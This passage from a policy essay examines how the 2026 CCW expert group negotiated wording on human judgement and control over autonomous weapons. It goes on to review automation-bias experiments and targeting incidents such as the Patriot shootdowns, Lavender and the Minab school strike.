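Limits also go out of date during the attack. If refugees turn onto the officer's road, a strike may become unlawful even though the aircraft still complies with every parameter she gave it. The ICRC accepts that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions by themselves, given the duty to call off an attack that has become unlawful. Norway similarly said at the September meeting that an assessment before activation is sometimes enough but not always. A shorter flight leaves less time for things to change. The ICRC also thinks the rules on precautions may require the army to use a weapon that somebody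 can stop, if that is feasible.

Control in advance is hardest to reconcile with the weapons that armies now want most. The ICRC says its restrictions are grounded in present practice, in which people supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and use most of them where there are no civilians. It also reports that armies are investing in loitering munitions and swarms, and widening the range of targets and situations. A drone built to keep going after the enemy has jammed its link is designed to operate without the third kind of measure, human supervision. Boulanin and colleagues would respond by tightening the other two, but the drone's purpose makes that difficult. If it takes two hours to reach its target, a lorry driving at 30 kilometres an hour may have moved 60 kilometres by the time it arrives. The army can have the drone search a small area that the lorry has probably left,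 or a large one that nobody has been able to assess.

The problem is smaller when the target doesn't move. A drone can fly 200 kilometres with its search function switched off and search for an air defence radar only in a small area at the end. But it must detect when it has reached that area, and an enemy who jams its communications link will probably jam its satellite navigation too. A time limit is harder to defeat than an area limit because a timer needs no external signal. However, if the drone has strayed over a town, it may attack something there before the time runs out.

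## Human judgement and the wording agreed in September 2026

The American government prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and kept this wording when it revised it in January 2023.

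The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons twice, before development starts and before troops receive them, though the Pentagon's second-in-command can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

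It also doesn't define "appropriate". One American commander could decide that the officer exercises enough judgement over her aircraft by choosing the road, the hour and the pattern. Another could insist that she watch the video and confirm that the target is a tank. This vagueness is less harmful in an internal order than it would be in a treaty, because the Pentagon can correct a subordinate who interprets the word too loosely, while nobody has that authority over another state's army.

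### Judgement before launch and control afterwards

A person can finish making a judgement before a weapon is launched, whereas control suggests a power that she still has afterwards. The officer exercises judgement when she studies the road, decides that tanks there are worth destroying, and concludes that the likely harm to civilians is acceptable. If her aircraft has no radio link, she cannot control it after launch, but her judgement is no less complete.

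Someone can also have control without exercising judgement. An officer who approves 240 targets in a shift could stop any of the strikes but hardly considers them. A text that required only control would allow approvals like hers, just as requiring only judgement would allow weapons that nobody can recall. Requiring both helps only if the text also specifies how a person's judgement should affect what the weapon does.

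In a United Nations transcript of the debate on the definition, Israel argued that human judgement can end before the strike. Once the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target, it said, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". That describes the pilot of a lock-on drone well, since she has marked a particular vehicle, but it fits the officer less well because she has only described the kind of vehicle she wants to hit.

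### How the clause changed between December and September

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States "should ensure" it through five measures, among others:

- Forces operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command. A human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
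- Those responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
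- Users keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The experts then spent much of 2026 on the first sentence. The record of their last week is mostly automatic transcripts from the United Nations (2026). These are not official records and regularly turn the abbreviation LAWS into "laws" or "loss", but they show fairly clearly what each government wanted.

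| Version | Words used | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | |
| Draft report, July 2026 | "human judgment and control" | A separate paragraph deals with context, and the draft makes clear that control need not be constant or direct |
| Chair's suggestion, August 2026 | "control and human judgment" | People may exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine that the attack will be lawful |
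| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | The words "as feasible" qualify how people consider the circumstances |

The chair, In den Bosch, reversed the order to satisfy governments that had objected to the joined phrase. One of them, Israel, told the meeting on 1 September that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon. Israel said people could exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set its operational parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it, without supervising every stage.

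After the reversal, the word "human" describes only the judgement. The United Kingdom welcomed this, calling human mechanisms "only one facet of the broader set of controls" that compliance may require. For the officer's aircraft, the other controls might include a built-in fail-safe or a standing order against launching without pictures taken that day. These limit what the aircraft can hit, even though nobody controls it during the flight.

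Pakistan warned that a reader could now conclude that "a machine could control itself". The warning was reasonable, because Finland, which accepted the chair's wording, told the same meeting that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack at any point. Finland meant this as reassurance, but software that calls off its own attack is the kind of control that Pakistan did not want the clause to count.

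Even the December order was a concession for Belgium, which had begun by asking for meaningful human control. China wanted human control to be the core of the clause because it regards judgement as part of control, and it supported going back to the July wording. States therefore did not divide simply into supporters and opponents of a treaty.

### "Directly or indirectly, provided they determine"

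The second sentence of the chair's suggestion restored some of what the first had dropped. It specified that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with the law.

Bangladesh feared that the word "indirectly" would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", and Sri Lanka called the word a critical legal loophole. Suppose a general signs an order once a year approving a type of aircraft for use anywhere along the front. He has some indirect control over every strike that follows, but he doesn't know where each strike will happen, what its target will be or whether a clinic is nearby. Bangladesh wanted the determination to concern the effects and circumstances of the particular attack, so the annual order would not qualify.

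Pakistan objected to the word "provided". As the sentence stood, making the determination was enough to satisfy the requirement, so the determination could replace control when it should have been the reason for it. An officer could conclude in good faith that her aircraft would strike only tanks, launch it with no means of restraining it, and still comply.

Israel holds that IHL requires no human determination. It disliked the same words for the opposite reason, because they might require a determination for each use. Israel's version would have people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided that the use of laws will comply with applicable IHL". Under that wording, no one would have to make a determination as long as the result was lawful.

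That is hard to reconcile with the law, because proportionality depends on what someone expected before the attack, and the result alone cannot show whether the attack was proportionate. The United Kingdom, which supported Israel on the order of the words, made this point about the First Additional Protocol. It proposed to connect the two concepts by describing control as the means by which armed forces carry out their legal judgements. Japan supported the proposal, partly because other delegations had complained that a determination alone was not enough.

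### Whether someone must be able to act after launch

Ireland wanted to add that people must stay able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Several governments that wanted a strong text supported the addition, which caused the sharpest disagreement of the day.

Singapore replied that the proposal seemed to demand constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. It said that in air defence a threat arrives within seconds and a person probably could not intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Both are right about the ship's gun, whose crew may have 14 seconds or less.

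Norway offered a narrower interpretation, in which a person must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon only when the law requires that judgement. Norway would have kept the July draft's assurance that control need not be constant or direct. It would also have mentioned reassessment explicitly, because circumstances change and the First Additional Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians.

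On this interpretation, the captain of the ship usually has enough control. She made her judgement when she turned on automatic mode, and she can turn it off when she learns that a friendly helicopter is coming. Whether the officer has enough control depends on what might happen on the road. If refugees might turn onto it during the flight, she must be able to call the aircraft back. If she expects the enemy to jam her link, she may launch only where she has good reason to think that nothing important will change.

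The United States acknowledged Ireland's concern about long gaps between a human judgement and the strike. It proposed a new measure to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" or otherwise to monitor and intervene, but only to the extent feasible. Under that wording, if jamming makes a recall infeasible, the measure requires nothing, and the other rules determine whether the officer's launch is lawful.

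Pakistan thought the gap between the two camps was small. Both accept that people must give effect to their judgements. The United States' position, as Pakistan understood it, was that people do this by acting with care and diligence. Pakistan wanted them to have an actual ability to act, because a diligent commander may have a weapon she cannot restrain.

The American position has some support in existing law, which requires only feasible precautions. But the duty to cancel an attack is worded differently, since it applies once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. An army could avoid this duty by using weapons that send back no information about what they detect, because it would never become apparent to anyone that an attack was unlawful. Norway's wording is the better proposal because it would close this gap and still allow the ship's gun. However, armies would have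 to give up some attacks when their communications are jammed.

### The measures one by one

By September the list had gone from five measures to four. It no longer included the measure on perimeters and military objects, although the measure limiting the weapon's operation still mentioned geographical scope.

The first measure was the responsible chain of command, which concerns how an army is organised, not the criminal-law doctrine of command responsibility. Alone it requires little, because every regular army already has a chain of command. The December text added a human assessment of the legal obligations, which is more useful. The United States wanted to make the assessment a separate measure covering the weapon's anticipated effects, including civilian deaths and damage. This is clearer than the December wording, because an officer can assess how many people live beside a road more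 easily than she can "assess legal obligations". China considered "responsible" too subjective, and Israel found the mixture of legal, ethical and command issues confusing. In the revised draft the chair put the chain of command and the assessment in separate subparagraphs.

The second measure concerned limiting the weapon's effects through the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. The September draft required only that users be able to limit the effects. Bangladesh thought that words such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. The United States also found "can" too weak, because being able to limit harm is not enough to comply with the law. But it wanted people to limit effects "as necessary" under the existing rules, and to be free to move or postpone an attack instead of shortening it. China wanted to keep the types of target and drop the rest.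 The draft no longer included a cap on the number of engagements, which Denmark welcomed. Switzerland said the experts had cut the practical measures considerably, "perhaps already too much".

Changes to the mission parameters produced more disagreement. Under the September draft, the weapon could not substantially modify them unless a human made or authorised the change. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL. If the target tank leaves the search area, the draft requires the aircraft to stop at the edge or request authorisation. Israel's version would let it follow the tank into the next valley if a strike there would be lawful, and only the aircraft could decide that during the flight. The officer set the edge of the area partly because she did not trust the aircraft to make such decisions.

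Belgium noticed that the draft allowed any human to authorise the change, so the weapon could send its request to an employee of the manufacturer. It proposed the wording "a human operating the system" instead. The United States objected to the whole measure on practical and legal grounds, and China feared that it would lead to constant human control.

The chair replaced "substantially" with "material" in the revised draft because he thought the older term was unhelpfully ambiguous (United Nations, 2026, transcript for the morning of 3 September). Lawyers who review weapons know the new term better, as the United Kingdom had pointed out, but somebody still has to decide what is material. Extending the search by 200 metres into a village may matter far more than extending it by two kilometres in a desert. The measure was still in the text on the evening of 4 September, when Türkiye recorded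 its understanding that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a human has already authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself.

The last measure was deactivation "in a timely manner". The United States objected that IHL sets no general time limits on how long a weapon may operate. It suggested language from the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which an army would, where feasible, neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves the military purpose it was activated for. This would help with a mine that stays in the ground after the war has moved on, but not with refugees on the officer's road, because her aircraft still serves its purpose while it is looking for tanks. The refugees would depend on the separate American measure on cancelling an attack, which also applies only where feasible. China proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction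 "as needed", without mentioning timing.

### Duties or a list of options

A government could accept all of these measures and still deny that it must apply them. The December wording already used the verb "should". Norway said the sentence introducing the list in September made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, and called this quite clever.

The ICRC insisted that all of the measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, although their details will vary. It argued that the measures are already general and contain no thresholds, so making them optional would leave them meaningless. Canada held that the measures depend on context and are not cumulative obligations. Israel proposed that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list, and Australia refused to support wording that required them in all circumstances. Pakistan would have preferred binding language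 but accepted the chair's ambiguous wording because it feared that reopening the sentence would turn the measures into a list from which states could choose.

Some of this disagreement is about measures that make no sense for certain weapons. A missile that flies for 20 seconds hardly needs a deactivation switch, so a state can reasonably object to a list that applies in full to every weapon. But the governments that called the list optional did not say which measures they would apply to a drone that searches for two hours.

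The United States came closest to doing so. It named three measures that it considers always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Feasibility would affect how thorough these measures are, but an army would always have to take them. Ways of intervening or neutralising the weapon, however, might sometimes not be feasible at all. This minimum is lower than the ICRC's, but states could not choose which of the three measures to take. An officer who launched her aircraft without assessing who might be on the road would have skipped a step that even the United States considers compulsory.

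On 3 September, the words "as feasible" appeared in the paragraph about the circumstances that people must consider. Sri Lanka argued that the words could turn a legal duty into an operational preference, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript for that afternoon. It feared that an army in intense fighting would declare supervision unfeasible. Stop Killer Robots, which had no seat in that evening's informal talks, also objected. The American statement two days earlier illustrates a possible narrower meaning, in which a commander with five minutes makes a five-minute assessment, but the phrase does not rule out the broader reading that Sri Lanka feared.

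### What the experts cut

On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture, the first to be cut that week. The December version had called on states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which belongs in treaties, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Germany and others regretted the removal, and Germany put on record that it still considers the subject part of any future negotiation.

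More cuts followed before the adoption. Human Rights Watch listed them in its account of the final report:

- references to design and development;
- references to international law other than IHL;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

An officer can only use controls that engineers have built into a weapon, such as a recall function. The December text said that the prohibitions, requirements and measures must be taken into account in "design, development, and use". On 2 September, Russia asked to delete the later version of this paragraph because it thought the paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons already covered the subject. Legal reviews do cover part of it, because they take place before an army fields a weapon and can reveal that it lacks a necessary control. But Türkiye, which never joined the First Additional Protocol, declared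 that each state would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

The narrowing to IHL may have less effect on the officer, whose attack takes place in a war. Pakistan and Ukraine wanted the broader reference partly for the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state must answer for a violation. That law applies whether or not the set of elements mentions it. Losing the ethical considerations matters more to anyone who accepts the dignity argument, because existing law has no clear rule to replace them.

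The four technical terms had the most detailed defence. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript for the morning of 2 September, Pakistan argued that a person can determine that an attack will be lawful only if she can anticipate what the weapon will do (predictability). Her determination means little unless the weapon consistently behaves as she anticipated (reliability). After a bad strike, investigators can establish what happened and who was at fault only if the weapon left a record (traceability) and someone can make sense of its behaviour (explainability). According to another United Nations (2026) transcript, Ukraine told a later meeting that day that wanting a predictable and reliable weapon was "ordinary common sense".

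Russia said it did not understand what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them, but offered to work on definitions. The United Kingdom noted that none of them has a distinct legal meaning. It said engineers call an AI system "traceable" when they can reconstruct its data and decision logic, not when they can find the person responsible. It suggested dropping traceability and keeping the other three. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" because no weapon is perfectly predictable.

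On 3 September the chair's revised draft kept predictability, reliability and traceability but dropped explainability, the opposite of the United Kingdom's choice. That afternoon a speaker from Nottingham University read out short definitions of all four terms, defining reliability as the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects. These definitions could have addressed Russia's complaint that the terms were unclear, but the experts had only a day and a half left to agree on them. By the early hours of 5 September the other three terms had also been removed.

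These deletions seem somewhat less dramatic given that the December 2025 text did not contain any of the four terms either. The chair had restored them during 2026. To achieve a similar result, the December text required tests, realistic simulations and training so that people would understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The officer may learn from tests that, in fog, her aircraft mistakes one civilian vehicle in ten for a tank. But the text does not require reliability, so nothing in it suggests that this error rate is too high.

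### A monumental result or a minimum

Before the adoption, Türkiye made a formal statement, which appears in the United Nations transcript for 4 September. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, that "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing IHL, and that the phrase did not require constant direct control. Türkiye would read "must" throughout the text as referring to duties each state already has. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

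The statement expresses Türkiye's view and does not bind other states. But Australia and Israel had also said that control and judgement are means of complying with the law, not a separate obligation, while Belgium and Ireland wanted more than a restatement of IHL. All of them accepted the same wording despite these differences, so the agreement does not show that they accepted the same duty.

In den Bosch regarded the outcome as monumental. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus and called it an important step, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. This view has some merit, because Russia, the United States, Israel and China had all accepted a text in which compliance with the law requires human judgement and some form of control. A government that claimed a machine can make the legal judgement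 by itself would now have to explain why it had agreed to that text.

Austria's disappointment is easier to justify if the text is meant to guide an officer. The text does not settle whether she must be able to recall her aircraft, and governments disagree about whether she must take all the measures or only those that suit her. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch praised the draft's emphasis on the role of humans. After the adoption, it described the final report as significantly watered down but still considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

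The last two days also showed that supporters of a stronger text could do little to protect it. On 3 September, Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum it needed and warned that any further dilution would jeopardise the whole package. Norway said the room for agreement was "razor-thin". The experts then removed the remaining technical terms, and neither country blocked the result. Both probably judged that a weaker text was better than none after three years of work, and they may well have been right. But every government that wants less regulation has now seen that such warnings can be ignored, and any later CCW talks are subject to the same consensus rule.

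## Whether people in the required role can exercise judgement

A rule that a person must approve each target, or be able to stop a strike, only helps if that person can do the job. Their control is real if they could have decided otherwise, for good reasons and in time. Whether an officer who approves 240 targets in a shift has that control depends on what she can find out about each target and how her superiors would react if she rejected fifty.

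*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals mostly with civilian systems, sets out conditions for real oversight. The overseer must know that she may override the machine, and she must have trained on cases in which it was wrong. She needs to see its confidence and its limits when she decides. Overriding it must not harm her career, as it might if her unit counts the targets she processes.

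*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that realistic conditions systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The experimental results are more mixed.

### Following a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequately checking it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments did better than those with the computer.

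Students with the computer made errors of omission, missing problems because the computer had not flagged them, and errors of commission, following its advice although their instruments contradicted it. The officer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a column of refugees because her software did not highlight it, and an error of commission if she approves a tractor that it labelled a tank. A rule that she must approve every target makes her look at the software's labels, but doesn't make her search for what it missed.

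Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, framed their task as drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had warned them that mistakes could kill children. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

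| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These are high rates of deference to random advice. But the participants were unsure of their own answers, averaging about 55 per cent confidence, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. Deferring to a partner that seems more competent can be reasonable, though they had no evidence that the robot was more competent. An officer with a new targeting system might be in a similar position. Months of use might not help her much, because she may never learn who was in the vehicle her strike destroyed.

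In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how experience with AI affects reliance on it. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents saw a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answers.

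People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Trust in the AI seems to increase with a little familiarity but decrease with a lot. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures measure how much people relied on the AI and don't directly measure how often it misled them.

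### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where respondents could check the AI's advice for themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The totals behind these percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. In the researchers' statistical model, the rates for trials with wrong advice only were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

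The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but the model does not adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which chatbots became common. The cadets did take the adviser's testing into account. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described its testing as unfinished.

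Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrusted the AI more often than they trusted it too much. That figure looks inflated because it appears to count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including those whose answer was already right. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, roughly the total number of easier trials in which they received AI advice.

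*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes a much larger experiment with serving personnel. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that armies use in targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias.

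This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But soldiers could trust a machine less than they trust an intelligence officer and still approve too many wrong targets from both. An explanation that makes them trust the machine as much as the officer is an improvement only if the machine is as reliable as the officer.

The officer must also weigh civilian lives against military advantage. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre, then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30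 changed again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence.

So the cadets who deferred to the robot did not do so because it was a machine. The result is still uncomfortable for anyone who wants a human to judge proportionality, because about half of the cadets' judgements shifted towards a single written recommendation. Some of the shift may come from the study's design. Every cadet received advice and answered the same question three times, which could have suggested to them that the researchers expected a change.

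### From the laboratory to combat

Researchers can plant a wrong answer in an experiment and count how many people accept it. This is hardly possible in a war, where often nobody knows the right answer. But experimental results depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several of the studies reporting automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did work like their own, the bias was much weaker or absent. Trained officers may therefore do better than Holbrook's participants.

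Other differences suggest that operators may do worse than laboratory participants, who are usually rested and safe and have no commander waiting for their answer. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested software that points out possible threats in undersea images. The software did not improve detection when people were alert. When they were tired, their detection did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

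Real systems are also right far more often than the random advisers in these experiments, and this reliability can make their users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose 12 of the officer's 240 targets are wrong and she catches six, so six wrong strikes go ahead. Engineers then improve the software until only three targets are wrong, but she has come to trust it and catches one. Wrong strikes fall from six to two, even though her approval has become a weaker check.

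### Two aircraft over Iraq

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made more likely by a practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Britain's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, thought the classification criteria were too broad. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal and got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about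 a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board believed the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

On 2 April, the system mistook an American Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the commander ordered the launchers readied but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people in charge had not understood that the order to ready the launchers was their last decision before the battery fired.

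The US Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile will produce about as many false alarms as true ones. A crew that knows this has good reason to wait before firing, but nobody had trained the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado to look for false alarms.

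Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The navy's inquiry supports at least part of this account. It found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was diving.

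### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that listed suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man.

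The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, also think the first accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

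It is unclear how officers reviewed most of these targets. A final approval in 20 seconds could be reasonable if an analyst had already spent an hour on the evidence, but not if the 20 seconds were the whole review. And if Kahn and colleagues are right, automation bias may matter less than it seems. A commander who decides to accept one wrong name in ten has made the most important choice before any officer sees the list, and he may have fully understood it.

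### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall had separated them for about ten years.

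The American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets and weapons. Military Times, drawing partly on the Washington Post, reported that Maven included Anthropic's AI model Claude, which ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

What went wrong is less certain. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays what officials told Bloomberg about it. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list a military facility. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. *Humans — not AI — are to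 blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) has a different emphasis. Its sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists, and Albergotti suggested that software could have found the school with an internet search.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). No available report establishes that software chose the school on its own. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans always make the final decision. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

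Petraeus is probably right, but his answer doesn't settle whether the control was real. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last day or two. Unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones, they had little reason to doubt the database. A reviewer in that position could have had plenty of time and the freedom to refuse, and still approved the strike, because the reason to refuse was in a system she could not see.

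War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, the "triage trap", in which AI filters the options before a commander sees them. She may judge every target on her screen carefully and never learn of a safer one that the software ranked too low to show her.

### What a treaty could require

The expert group's 2025 draft called on states to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as much as possible. This lets each army choose its own remedies, and the evidence that the obvious ones work is mixed.

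Training is the usual proposal. A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Such training might make the officer more sceptical of a label without helping her notice the refugees. Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that training and new procedures do not address all the causes of apparent over-reliance. The West Point results are encouraging, but cadets differ from civilians in many ways, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference.

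Two-person crews in the same experiment made these errors as often as individuals did, so requiring a second person to approve may not prevent them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling airline pilots they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered warning signs that had never appeared, so investigators need a recording of what was on an officer's screen and should not rely on her memory of it.

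Interfaces that give the officer something to check have more promise. At Minab, a display could have shown how old the entry was and that an analyst had contradicted it. A display could also have shown the Patriot crew how closely the Tornado's flight matched a missile's. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people verify the advice independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* proposes that armies set standards for reliability and monitorability when they buy such systems.

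Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, which reduced overtrust in a study on planning healthy meals. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because their participants had already committed to an answer and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. The participants could also look at the final image for as long as they liked, but it no longer carried its symbol, so they could learn nothing more from it. A minimum time to decide will help the officer only if she can use it to call an observer or open another database.

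None of these experiments compared people who approve ten targets an hour with people who approve a hundred, so the case for limiting the rate depends mostly on arithmetic. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 50 officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in 47 days. An army can review targets carefully if it accepts the delay or assigns more people.

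Shereshevsky gives another reason to slow down, which would apply even if every target were lawful. The law permits armies to attack military targets but does not require them to attack every one, and in the past armies could not find most of them. He contrasts human analysts who identify 100 targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day. A limit per officer would not solve this, because the army could add officers. He suggests tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that such systems assist, for example by presuming a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. All these measures would matter most for target lists, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover.

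### When oversight becomes an excuse

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, mostly for civilian uses such as courts and welfare offices. He concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame from the agencies and companies responsible for a system to the employee who uses it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) is nearly as pessimistic, since the instructions for its workshop participants stated that overseers cannot increase the accuracy of AI systems.

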